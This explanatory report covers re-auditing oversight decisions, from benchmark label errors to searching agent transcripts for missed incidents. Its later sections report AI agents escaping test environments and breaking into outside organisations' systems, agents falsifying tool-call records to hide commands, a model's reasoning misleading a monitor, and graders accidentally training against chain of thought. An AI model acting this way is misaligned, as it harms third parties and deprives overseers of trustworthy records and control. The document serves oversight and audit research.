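Nobody can calculate how far the FBI's filters moved its figure, because nobody knows how often examiners overstated the evidence in the cases left out. In AI, the correct label is known for almost every image in the validation set of ImageNet, a collection of photographs each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. People have relabelled all 50,000 images in that set twice. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used the new labels to study what he calls failure screens.

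When models score so well on a benchmark that it no longer separates them, its builders often keep only the items that strong models still get wrong. In an image benchmark, this selects mislabelled images as well as hard ones, because a model that correctly recognises a photograph is marked wrong if the label is mistaken. The builders assume that the remaining items are hard, but the models' failures alone don't show which are hard and which are mislabelled.

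Guo ran 66 image classifiers, all trained on ImageNet's labels, over the validation set and compared their failures with the newer relabelling. In the whole set, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The figure was 28% among the images that ResNet-50, a common classifier, failed on. All 66 classifiers failed on the same 1,892 images, and of the 1,833 for which the relabelling gave a clear answer, 61% had a wrong label. Under the older relabelling, more labels are wrong but the pattern is the same: 69% among the shared failures and 15.7% overall. Only 11% of the shared failures were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the failures a benchmark builder wants.

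Guo's formula for the effect applies to any filter:

share wrong among the selected = share wrong overall × (share of wrong items selected ÷ share of all items selected)

The screen that required all 66 classifiers to fail selected 3.75% of the images with a clear answer. Labels were wrong for 11.1% of these images overall and 61% of those selected, so the screen must have caught about 21% of the wrong labels. That is roughly 1,120 of 5,410, which means it missed nearly 4,300. A stricter screen has a higher hit rate but misses more errors. On ImageNet, each time Guo halved the number of images selected, the share of wrong labels among them rose by a factor of about 1.4.

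Later filtering can undo this effect. ImageNet-A is a published benchmark of photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassified, but an annotator who labelled a sample of it for Guo found only 10% of the labels wrong, about the same as in ImageNet. Its builders restricted the models to 200 classes, which removed many failures on both correctly and wrongly labelled images. People then picked out the clear pictures by hand, which probably removed wrong labels too. The 10% is uncertain because it excludes 60 of the 200 sampled images, which the annotator called unclear. If all 60 labels were right, the rate would be 7%, and if all were wrong, 37%.

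### Errors on which the old verdict and the new tool agree

One way to save effort in a re-audit is to run the new tool on every case and send only its disagreements with the old verdicts to adjudication. This method cannot reveal correlated errors. If the original rater and the new tool both approve a faulty answer, the adjudicator never receives it, so more careful adjudication does not help.

Such errors can be common. The median ImageNet classifier in Guo's study disagreed with only 53% of the wrong labels. ImageNet classifiers learn from labels that people made in much the same way, so they have probably learned some of the same mistakes.

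ResNet-50's prediction differed from the original label on 11,518 of the images with a clear answer, and about 3,180 of those labels were wrong. It matched the label on the other 37,394, of which about 2,230 were wrong. A perfect adjudicator who checked every disagreement would find about 3,180 errors. The adjudicator could accurately report that 28% of the checked labels were wrong, or that the check found errors in 6.5% of the whole set, but neither figure is close to the real error rate of 11.1%.

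To learn how many errors a tool shares with the first judge, auditors have to check some of the items where the two agree, as Land did with the unflagged items in his benchmark audit.

### Random, stratified and for-cause designs

The ImageNet figures also make it possible to compare designs on equal terms. Suppose that a reviewer can afford to check 1,000 labels and judges each one correctly:

| Design | Labels checked | Errors expected | Rate the reviewer can estimate |
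|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,000 from the whole set | 111 | The whole set |
| For-cause | 1,000 on which ResNet-50 disagrees | 276 | The disagreements only |
| Mixed | 700 disagreements and 300 agreements, each drawn at random | 211 | Each group, and from these the whole set |

A reviewer who spends two minutes on each label finds about three errors an hour with the random design and about eight with the for-cause design. The same reviewer would find about 18 an hour by starting with the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

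The advantage of a targeted search over a random sample grows as errors become rarer. If one closed alert in 10,000 hides a real break-in, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. A search for suspicious commands or unexpected network traffic is far more likely to find it. When each error leaves a person in prison or a security hole open, it would be hard to justify spending most of the available hours on decisions that are probably sound. The FBI review was meant to find defendants who deserved notification, so it made sense to start with convictions that rested on a hair match. But people then misread its result as a general error rate.

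A stratified design divides the archive into groups, such as decades, examiners or types of alert, and samples each group separately so that small but important ones are represented. Texas did something similar for hair comparison. According to the Virginia Department of Forensic Science, the Texas Forensic Science Commission asked laboratories for their first ten hair cases from each decade and received 693, of which 287 had linked a hair to someone. The commission could obtain transcripts for 45 of these and found errors that called for notification in 22.

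Nobody chose the first ten cases of a decade because they looked bad, so although they are not a random sample, the Texas result is probably a better guide to ordinary practice than a set of complaints would be. The commission also added five death penalty cases because of the stakes, and none of them called for notification. Five cases are too few to show that capital trials were any better. Records were still missing under this design, and most of the 287 cases had no transcript to review.

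The mixed design in the table uses 300 checks on labels that nobody suspects and finds about 18 errors, a rate of 6%. Across all 37,394 such labels, that rate gives roughly 2,230 errors that a for-cause review would never have found. The reviewer has to weight each group by its size, because pooling the 1,000 checks without weights would give an error rate of 21%, nearly double the true one.

A company that rechecks its monitor's closed alerts could use a mixed design by drawing a fixed number at random each month, before anyone looks at the monitor's scores, and spending the remaining hours on the alerts that look worst. If the random cases turn up a kind of error that the suspicious ones never contain, the company knows that it is looking for the wrong signs. It should also mix the two groups and hide from reviewers which group each alert came from. Otherwise, reviewers may be quicker to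 find fault with the suspicious alerts and may skim the random ones.

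## Using stronger models to recheck answers and human labels

Labels are the easiest oversight decisions to recheck with a stronger model. Many are public, and the model needs little more than the item and the recorded verdict. Song and colleagues ran 8,500 pairs of preference labels through Gemini 3.1 Pro in 14 minutes. When the model and the old label differ, someone still has to decide which is right, and expert time is much scarcer than model time. Most of these audits therefore use models to choose which items the experts review.

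### The usual procedure

Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, rechecked a benchmark that asks which dictionary meaning a word has in a sentence. One item reads "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", and the answer key took "study" to mean the activity of investigating. The next sentence mentions a report, so the word more likely means the written document. The benchmark had 4,917 items, and other researchers had already corrected it by hand in 2022. The team's procedure is typical:

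1. Models answer the items again. Here the main ones were eight variants of GPT-5.5.
2. The team lists the items on which the models reject the old label most consistently. At least six of the eight variants rejected the label on 363 items. Requiring only five would have added 59 more.
3. People judge the listed items. Three lexicographers each reviewed all 363, without knowing which meaning was the old label or which the models preferred, and without seeing each other's choices.
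4. A rule fixed in advance settles the label. If two lexicographers chose the same meaning, it became the label. If two could not answer, or all three chose differently, the team dropped the item.

The lexicographers changed 211 labels and upheld 96, and the team dropped the other 56 items. If the team had overwritten every label the models rejected, it would have replaced 96 labels that the lexicographers confirmed. The benchmark may need more than 211 changes, because nobody reviewed the 4,554 items the models had not flagged.

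The review was not perfectly blind, because the software highlighted meanings that earlier annotators or the models had judged plausible. This made long lists easier to navigate ("field" has 17 meanings). Reviewers were told that a highlight was not a hint, but the highlights may still have influenced some choices.

OpenAI's 2024 CriticGPT audit was an early version of this procedure, but its reviewers read the model's critique before judging an answer. A good critique can direct tired reviewers to bugs they would have missed, but it also gives them the model's conclusion before they reach their own. Some later audits, including the word-sense audit, use models to find suspect cases but hide the models' opinions from the human judges.

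Later audits also tend to use several models, or several runs of one model, because a single verdict is unreliable. When Song and colleagues asked Gemini to judge 99 pairs a second time, with its randomness setting at zero, it changed its verdict on nine of them.

### Medical scores recomputed by models and physicians

In some datasets the first judge was a model. MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can read a patient's notes and compute one of 55 medical scores, such as the risk of hospital readmission. Its builders used GPT-4 to extract the facts from each note and a script to turn them into a score. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) found several kinds of mistake in the results. GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin in one note, and the script for a coma scale counted one value twice.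 Another question asked for a correction that applies to patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

The team first had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each of the 1,047 test labels five times, using the record of how GPT-4 and the scripts had produced them. Gemini marked 279 labels (26.6%) as wrong in at least four of the five runs. The team then had it recompute every score five times without seeing the old label. The runs agreed closely enough to settle 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new score differed from the old one by more than 5%, and in another 66, Gemini marked the notes as not supporting any score. These 286 cases make up 27.3% of the test set. The two percentages nearly match, but this is weak confirmation because the same model produced both.

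Three physicians then worked out the scores in 50 cases, with one physician per case, mostly without seeing either label. They agreed with Gemini's new label in 37 cases and with the original in 10. These figures don't represent the whole benchmark, because the team drew the cases from those where the two labels differed most.

The original label was wrong in 40 of the 50 flagged cases. If that rate held for all 286 disputed labels, about 229 would be wrong, or 22% of the test set. The true figure could be lower, because the original label is probably right more often where the dispute is milder. It could also be higher, because the 160 cases that Gemini could not settle are probably hard ones that GPT-4 also got wrong. Ye and colleagues call 27% a minimum, which seems too confident.

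Gemini's labels did not match the physicians' in 13 of the 50 cases. The team replaced those labels with the physicians' answers but relied largely on Gemini's labels for the cases no physician had seen.

### Physics questions that a strong model kept failing

In 2026, GPT-5.6-Sol, a leading OpenAI model, still scored below 50% on several physics benchmarks, although physicists who used such models at work thought they were much better than that. Ansari, Sun and colleagues asked physicists to find out why in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026).

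They ran the model on four benchmarks and sent for review only the questions on which the original grader had marked every attempt wrong. The model had up to five attempts on PHYBench and on HLE-Physics, the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, and one attempt on the other two. Physics PhD students then decided whether the fault lay with the question or its answer key, with the grader, or with the model:

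| Benchmark | Questions run | Marked wrong and reviewed | Question or key at fault | Grader at fault | Model at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

In the first three benchmarks, which draw on public exercises and exams, the reviewers blamed the benchmark or its grader in 148 of 152 cases and the model in the other four.

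Some of the faults are easy to check. PHYBench's grader, a program that compares formulas, gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the same quantity written as √6P/18. A PRISM-Physics question about how long an electron took to reach a detector didn't give the electron's speed or the distance. An HLE-Physics answer key gave −√2 as the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative.

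A strong model's recorded failures contain a disproportionate share of bad items, as did the ImageNet photographs that every classifier got wrong, so the 148 cases do not mean that 97% of the questions are broken. The reviewers found that 57 of the 300 questions in the three public-source benchmarks (19%) were faulty or had a faulty key. Nobody checked the questions that the model passed, and some of those may have wrong keys that its answers happened to match.

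For two other benchmarks, the physicists reviewed questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly. They found faults in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, which covers condensed matter theory, and in 21 of the 56 they examined in CritPt, a set of research-level problems. Only one specialist judged each question, but the review was not limited to the model's failures, so these rates are better evidence of how common bad questions are.

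The review of the other four benchmarks was less careful than the lexicographers' review because the students saw the model's answer and an AI-written preliminary review before they judged. Two students reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and chose the same category in only 71% of them. Much of the disagreement was over whether the question or the grader was at fault, and both choices meant that the model was not. The two students agreed in 174 cases (89%) on whether the model was at fault. A third review settled the rest.

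### The revision of FrontierMath

Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI with support from OpenAI. In a notice of 11 May 2026 on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid, but promised a thorough human review before it published new scores.

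The corrected version came out on 12 June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 338 remaining problems, so the original set had 350, and 42% of them had to be corrected or removed. That is more than the models' first estimate, possibly because the final count includes non-fatal errors. According to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary by the news aggregator backlist, models' scores generally rose and their rankings stayed broadly similar.

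### Finding bad labels from a table of scores

An examiner who sees the best students failing a question that the weakest ones pass will suspect the answer key. Land turned that suspicion into a test that needs only a table of which models matched the key on which items. It uses a standard formula from item response theory, the statistics of examinations:

P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

θ is the model's ability and b the item's difficulty, while a determines how sharply the two kinds of model separate. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. The chance of matching the key therefore starts at c, for a very weak model, and approaches d for a very strong one.

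The value of d should be close to 1 for a sound item, because a strong enough model will nearly always match the key, and close to 0 for an item with a wrong key, because the strongest models should almost never match it. Land fits the formula to each item with d = 1 and again with d = 0, and flags the item if d = 0 explains the models' answers better. This flagged 874 of 19,164 items.

One flagged item asked about business etiquette in Japan. The preferred answer in the key stated that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. An older automatic judge produced that label, and Land attributes the mistake to the judge's bias toward long answers.

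GPT-5.4 judged 81% of the flagged items to be faulty or subjective, after reading other models' arguments for and against each key. Land checked the top of the list by hand and found that GPT-5.4 had caught many real errors but had sometimes endorsed a key when "subjective" would have been more accurate. The 81% therefore reflects agreement between models more than confirmation by experts.

The mathematics improves only slightly on a simple count. Leaving subjective items aside, 95% of the method's top 200 items were mislabelled, compared with 91.5% when items were ranked by how many of the ten best models missed them. The method also needs many models. Its precision in the top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

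The method can flag a hard question as having a wrong answer key. Land assumed that the keys in GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written by experts, were right, but the method still flagged six of 165 questions. On these six, weak models seem to guess at random, while strong ones choose the same plausible wrong answer. This pattern looks the same as a wrong key in a table of scores, so an expert needs to check the flagged questions before anyone changes a label. The method's advantage is that a benchmark's publisher can rerun it at almost no cost once new models have been tested.

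### Wrong labels and disputed labels

A physicist can derive the right answer to a well-posed question, but which of two chatbot replies is better may be a matter of taste. Song and colleagues' audit of the HH-RLHF test set shows how much this difference affects the number of errors counted.

The researchers chose labels to check by measuring how a language model's confidence in each label changed after the model saw similar labeled conversations. They took the 450 most unusual cases and paired each with the similar conversation whose label conflicted with it most. Gemini then judged both labels in each pair and found 191 errors in all. It judged the flagged label wrong in 31.5% of cases, compared with 18.4% when the researchers chose labels at random.

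The team gave the same pairs to Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. At least two of the three models confirmed 118 errors, and all three confirmed only 38. No human reviewed any of them again.

Song and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how strict each model was. Gemini found an error in 38% of the pairs, Llama in 35% and Claude in 25%, so Claude did have a higher threshold for calling a label wrong. But if strictness explained everything, the other two models would also have objected to all of the roughly 113 pairs that Claude objected to, and any two models would have agreed on 87% to 97% of the pairs. They actually agreed on 60% to 68%, compared with the 53% to 57% expected if they had objected at random at the same rates. The models therefore disagreed a good deal about which labels were wrong, as well as about how wrong a label must be to count as an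 error.

The 38 unanimous errors are a safer count than the 191, although three models can agree because they share a preference or a mistake. Other models' answers support the smaller count, since they differed from the human label more often on the unanimous errors (87% to 95%) than on Gemini's full list. But they also differed on 53% to 61% of the flagged labels that Gemini had cleared, well above their usual 37%, so models and human raters often prefer different replies in this part of the dataset even where Gemini found no mistake.

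The instructions told the models not to report toss-ups as errors, but some of the error categories still depend heavily on personal preference. In the matching audit of the training set, the errors included choosing a reply with invented web addresses and choosing a reply that asked an unnecessary clarifying question over one that helped right away. Anyone can check whether a web address is real, but whether a clarifying question was unnecessary depends on the user.

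Experts also disagree about fine distinctions. The three lexicographers chose three different meanings for some of the hardest words, and their overall agreement on the reviewed items was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related meanings, GPT-5.5's score rose from 95.6% to 98.7%, so about 70% of its errors had been confusions between such meanings.

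Some comparisons have no correct label. In one safety item that Land found, a user asks how to beat his wife at checkers, and both replies refuse because they cannot help with violence, so reversing the label would not improve it. A benchmark should drop items like this, but correct the key when a label is factually wrong. Land thinks items without a clear winner may still be useful for training, because the noise averages out over many examples, but each one affects a benchmark's ranking.

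### Scores and rankings after correction

Correcting a benchmark usually raises the scores of strong models, which had been losing points for right answers. These are the physics scores in per cent, averaged over four attempts at each question (five for the original CritPt scores):

| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 39.5 → 87.6 | 26.5 → 90.2 | 46.5 → 89.9 |
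| PRISM-Physics | 7.5 → 84.8 | 13.0 → 94.6 | 11.3 → 87.8 |
| UGPhysics | 78.3 → 87.8 | 83.0 → 92.1 | 86.5 → 90.9 |
| HLE-Physics | 47.0 → 75.7 | 47.3 → 78.7 | 41.0 → 64.9 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 53.5 → 85.2 | 61.0 → 87.2 | 50.5 → 78.1 |
| CritPt | 28.6 → 78.2 | 32.3 → 87.5 | 17.7 → 54.6 |

On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol went from last to first, although its final lead over Gemini is only 0.3 points on 87 questions. It also overtook Gemini on UGPhysics. The design may have helped GPT-5.6-Sol, because in the first four benchmarks Ansari and colleagues removed a faulty question only if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed it. If GPT-5.6-Sol had matched a wrong answer key, the question stayed in and could still lower the other models' scores. CMT-Benchmark and CritPt do not have this problem, and the order of the three models did not change on either.

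Better grading accounts for much of the rise. When the physicists graded GPT-5.6-Sol against answers they had worked out themselves, it scored 82.6% on the original wording of the 56 reviewed CritPt questions. The published score of 32.3% covers all 70 questions, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. The official answers are also secret, so outsiders cannot check how many are wrong.

The word-sense study gives a cleaner comparison because Philippov and colleagues scored the same stored predictions against each version of the key. On the original key, SANDWiCH, a specialised system, scored 86.6%, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 85.6% and GPT-5.5 at 85.4%. On the final key, GPT-5.5 scored 95.6%, Claude 95.2% and SANDWiCH 85.2%.

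Of the 10.2 points GPT-5.5 gained under the new key, 6.4 came from the 2022 correction, which predates the model. The other 3.8 came from the latest changes, for which lexicographers reviewed only items whose labels GPT-5.5 had rejected. Claude Fable 5, released after those items were selected, gained 3.3 points from the same changes, which suggests that the selection did little to favour GPT-5.5 in particular. It may still favour language models as a group over older systems, because language models tend to interpret sentences in similar ways.

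### Models already trained on the bad labels

Correcting a benchmark's labels changes its scores immediately but doesn't change models already trained on the old labels. To measure how much the old labels harm training, Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same medical cases. They rewarded one copy for matching the original MedCalc labels and the other for matching Gemini's new ones. Both began at 28% on the 50 cases that physicians had scored. Late in training, the copy trained on the original labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on Gemini's labels averaged 51.9%.

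The 13.5-point gap is probably near the top of the range, because the 50 cases came from those where the two sets of labels differed most. On all 887 settled cases, the gap was 8.7 points. Even that comparison favours the second copy, since most of those answers came from the process that produced its training labels. On three related medical tests, the advantage was about one point.

Song and colleagues gained only half a point of accuracy by cleaning HH-RLHF. They also tracked a model as it trained on the original labels and found that it mostly failed to learn the bad ones. Near the end of training, the model preferred the rater's choice in 71% of clean pairs but only 41% of the pairs Gemini had faulted.

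Scattered mistakes like these seem to do limited harm because the correct labels around them train the model to do the opposite. A faulty medical script makes the same mistake every time, so a model can learn it as a rule. This may explain much of the difference between the two experiments, although they also used different training methods.

Philippov and colleagues used recent models to relabel SemCor, a dataset long used to train word-sense systems, and then retrained three older systems without changing their design. All three improved by several points on test sets that had not been relabelled.

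Bad labels can also reveal what a model has been trained on. Land looked at reward models, which score answers to help train other models. Most agreed with the answer key on about 38% of the preference items that the method had flagged as mislabelled, but Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed on 78%. Its training data may have contained those labels, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmarks. Land could not tell which, because the developers have not released the data. Correcting the answer keys would lower that model's benchmark score, but any chatbot already trained on its judgments would keep what it had learned.

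## Searching old transcripts for missed incidents

A preference label is a written verdict, so a checker can compare it with a new one. Most agent runs have no written verdict. They passed as normal because a monitor raised no alert or nobody looked. A developer that searches those runs for misconduct is re-auditing all of these implicit approvals at once, and it may hold hundreds of millions of transcripts, of which only a handful matter.

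### Narrowing millions of transcripts to a few

The search starts with a definition of the event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a computer system that belongs to someone outside the company. A filter that takes little compute then searches every transcript for text that such an event would leave behind. A language model reads what the filter keeps, and people read what the model flags and decide whether the event took place.

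Reading a few transcripts by hand helps define what to search for. In October 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, described a small search of this kind, covering 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 hacking exercises ten times. Staff first read some of the failed attempts and noticed that certain models were refusing the task. A keyword search then found a stock refusal in 30% of one model's transcripts. A count of tool calls showed that the same model had used the tool for submitting answers 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to enter refusals. Its pass rate was therefore a poor measure of how well it could hack.

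The search finds an incident only if no stage misses it. If the filter keeps 90% of the incidents, the model flags 80% of those, and people confirm 95% of the incidents it flags, the search finds 68% of them all (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95). The filter should err on the side of keeping transcripts, because the later stages cannot recover what it drops.

### Anthropic's search, July to September 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this first search, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs where Claude could have obtained internet access.

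Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the first day and identified three incidents by the end of the second. They involved six runs, four of which had attacked the same company, and the earliest dated from April. In every case Claude's prompt stated that it had no internet access, but the environment, which came from a partner company called Irregular, was misconfigured and the connection was open. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations affected. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions, so waiting for complaints would not have uncovered them.

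Anthropic first used an agentic search, in which AI agents decide where to look, because there were many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was preparing an outside review. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task.

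The January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The July search missed it because it never reached the transcript, so a more perceptive reader would not have helped. A developer can guard against this by listing every place it stores transcripts before searching, then checking off each one. An agentic search makes that harder because the agents may skip a folder without anyone realising.

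Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as training runs, helper agents' logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

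People could not have done the second stage, because reading 9.2 million transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person about 770 working years. If Claude had wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in every thousand, staff would still have needed roughly 1,500 hours to read about 9,200 false alarms at the same pace.

### What re-finding four known incidents proves

The scan found the known incidents again, which is a useful check on the method. The filter kept those transcripts, and Claude recognised the incidents in them. If the scan had missed even one, Anthropic would have had good reason to distrust the rest of the result.

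Four cases are still a small test of sensitivity. A scan that catches only half of all incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, and one that catches 80% would do so 41% of the time. The test is even weaker than these figures suggest, because they assume a random sample of the incidents in the archive and these four are not one. All four came from evaluations by the same partner, and in each the model had internet access it was not supposed to have. Anthropic knew this when it chose to filter for signs of internet access, so the scan would be expected to do well on these cases.

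The first stage could miss other kinds of misconduct, such as a model sabotaging its developer's code without mentioning a public address. The second stage could also miss incidents, because Claude was reading transcripts written by Claude models, and in the Mythos 5 case the model's reasoning had already misled one of Anthropic's monitors. The four incidents used to test the scan cannot include any that every version of Claude would overlook.

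For a stronger test, staff could plant fake transcripts containing many kinds of incident in the archive and count how many the scan returns. This would measure the scan's sensitivity only to the kinds of incident staff had thought of. To look for other kinds, people could read a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the filter dropped. But if 47 of those contained an incident, a sample of 10,000 would have only a 0.1% chance of including one.

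Anthropic's negative result also applies only to events above a severity threshold, so it does not rule out milder ones, such as a model probing an outside server and then stopping.

### OpenAI's scan for accidentally graded reasoning

A developer can search its archive for its own mistakes as well as its models'. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader (often another model) scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many safety researchers want developers to hide the trained model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, from the grader. If the grader sees it, the model may learn to leave out whatever the grader penalizes, which would leave less evidence for later searches of its transcripts.

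OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when graders have seen a model's reasoning during training, and ran it over past training runs. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the system found that this had happened during part of the training of several recent models, including in 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

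This fault is easier to recognise than a break-in, because a grader's input either contains the reasoning or does not. It is much harder to tell whether the fault changed the model. OpenAI reported that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores. Its measure of how much a monitor can learn from a model's reasoning also stayed fairly constant over the affected training.

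Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that saw a draft of OpenAI's account, mostly agreed that the damage was probably small. Its main reservation was that the measurements could miss a small effect, which might matter in a training run this large. For example, two graders that cannot see the reasoning might disagree about 3% of attempts just because their prompts differ slightly. If access to the reasoning changed another 1% of scores, nobody could tell.

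In the reviewer's hypothetical example, the model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only in those attempts. The average score would hardly change. During training, however, the model could learn to stop mentioning that desire, and the monitoring score would not change either, because the rest of the model's reasoning would look the same.

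The example concerns 0.1% of 1.5% of attempts, or 15 in every million. The reviewer wrote 150 in a million, apparently by mistake. The reviewer guesses that the whole training run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which would make the corrected share about 150 million tokens. The reviewer argues that even such a small share could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly reasoning degrades. The corrected figure weakens that argument, but the general point about scale still holds.

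OpenAI had tested this directly by training models with graders that saw their reasoning. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change. The reviewer found this convincing for properties such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but thought rare admissions of bad intent might respond differently. The reviewer said OpenAI's evidence had removed about 80% of the worry the discovery would otherwise have caused, and put the chance that the training had suppressed such admissions at perhaps 3%.

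Anthropic had made the same mistake on a larger scale, in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that someone who knew what to look for would probably have caught it by inspecting 100 random grader inputs. The chance of finding at least one faulty input in such a sample is 1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. A separate fault in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of including one.

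Finding faults that rare requires an automated check of far more episodes. Redwood Research suggests altering only the reasoning in stored attempts and seeing whether the grader's score changes. It speculates that one person could have noticed the 8% fault in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process for catching faulty training environments would have taken a couple of weeks.

### Three outsiders and 1,300 transcripts

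The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's search also led to an outside investigation, and its published account gives a rare measure of the labour involved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, interviewed nine of its researchers, and examined about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an improvised message board. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, of which they used about $400,000 worth.

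The transcripts alone were as long as roughly 10,000 novels, according to *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026). To read them all in six days, three people would each have had to finish more than 550 novels a day. Instead, AI agents did most of the reading, and the investigators looked closely at selected passages. The agents' reports ran to well over a thousand pages, so even those were too long to check properly.

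The computing cost is about $300 per transcript. At that rate, analyzing the 9.2 million flagged transcripts in Anthropic's scan would have cost nearly $3 billion, though Anthropic had a much simpler question to answer. A developer can afford analysis this detailed only after a cheaper method has found the incident.

Wijk and colleagues depended on OpenAI to select the transcripts. OpenAI first searched for signs of the intrusion and gave them about 285 transcripts. After they pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI searched for the address of the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. To test the coverage, they drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

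This is better evidence of coverage than Anthropic finding four incidents again, because the message board was a separate record of what the agents had done, and the investigators sampled it at random instead of relying on cases they already knew. The sample does not cover agents that communicated only elsewhere, though the investigators thought other channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages.

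The AI analysts made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One overlooked a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The transcripts were not fully reliable either. In more than 7% of them, agents had deliberately falsified tool calls so that the record showed a different command from the one they had run. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out tampering that left no trace.

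METR is to carry out a longer outside investigation of Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic agreed to give it an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. METR did not appear to have published any findings from the investigation by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's view of a broader Anthropic document from August, but is based on that document alone.

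### Counting incidents and estimating a rate

Dividing the number of incidents found by the number of transcripts searched gives a misleading rate. Anthropic's first search found six offending runs among 141,006, or one in 23,500. Its wider scan covered those six and the January run, making seven among 481 million, or one in 69 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000 even though Anthropic had found one more offending run, because most of the added transcripts came from settings in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible.

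A useful denominator would count only the runs in which the event could have happened. For these incidents, those are runs in which a model had instructions to attack something and a working internet connection. The 141,006 runs are closer to this than the 481 million, but they include the runs in which Claude could have obtained access, whether or not it did. The denominator should also separate the models, since an early Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 may behave very differently. The rate also depends on whether it counts runs or incidents, because four of the seven runs involved attacks on the same company and make up one incident. Run length matters too, since each of the seven lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which gives a model far more opportunity to misbehave than a short run does.

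UK AISI's *Incident Report* comes much closer to a rate. On 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff then reviewed all 122 runs of the evaluation, with automated scanning and expert reading. Internet access was on by design. They found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the scope of the test:

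| Models | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

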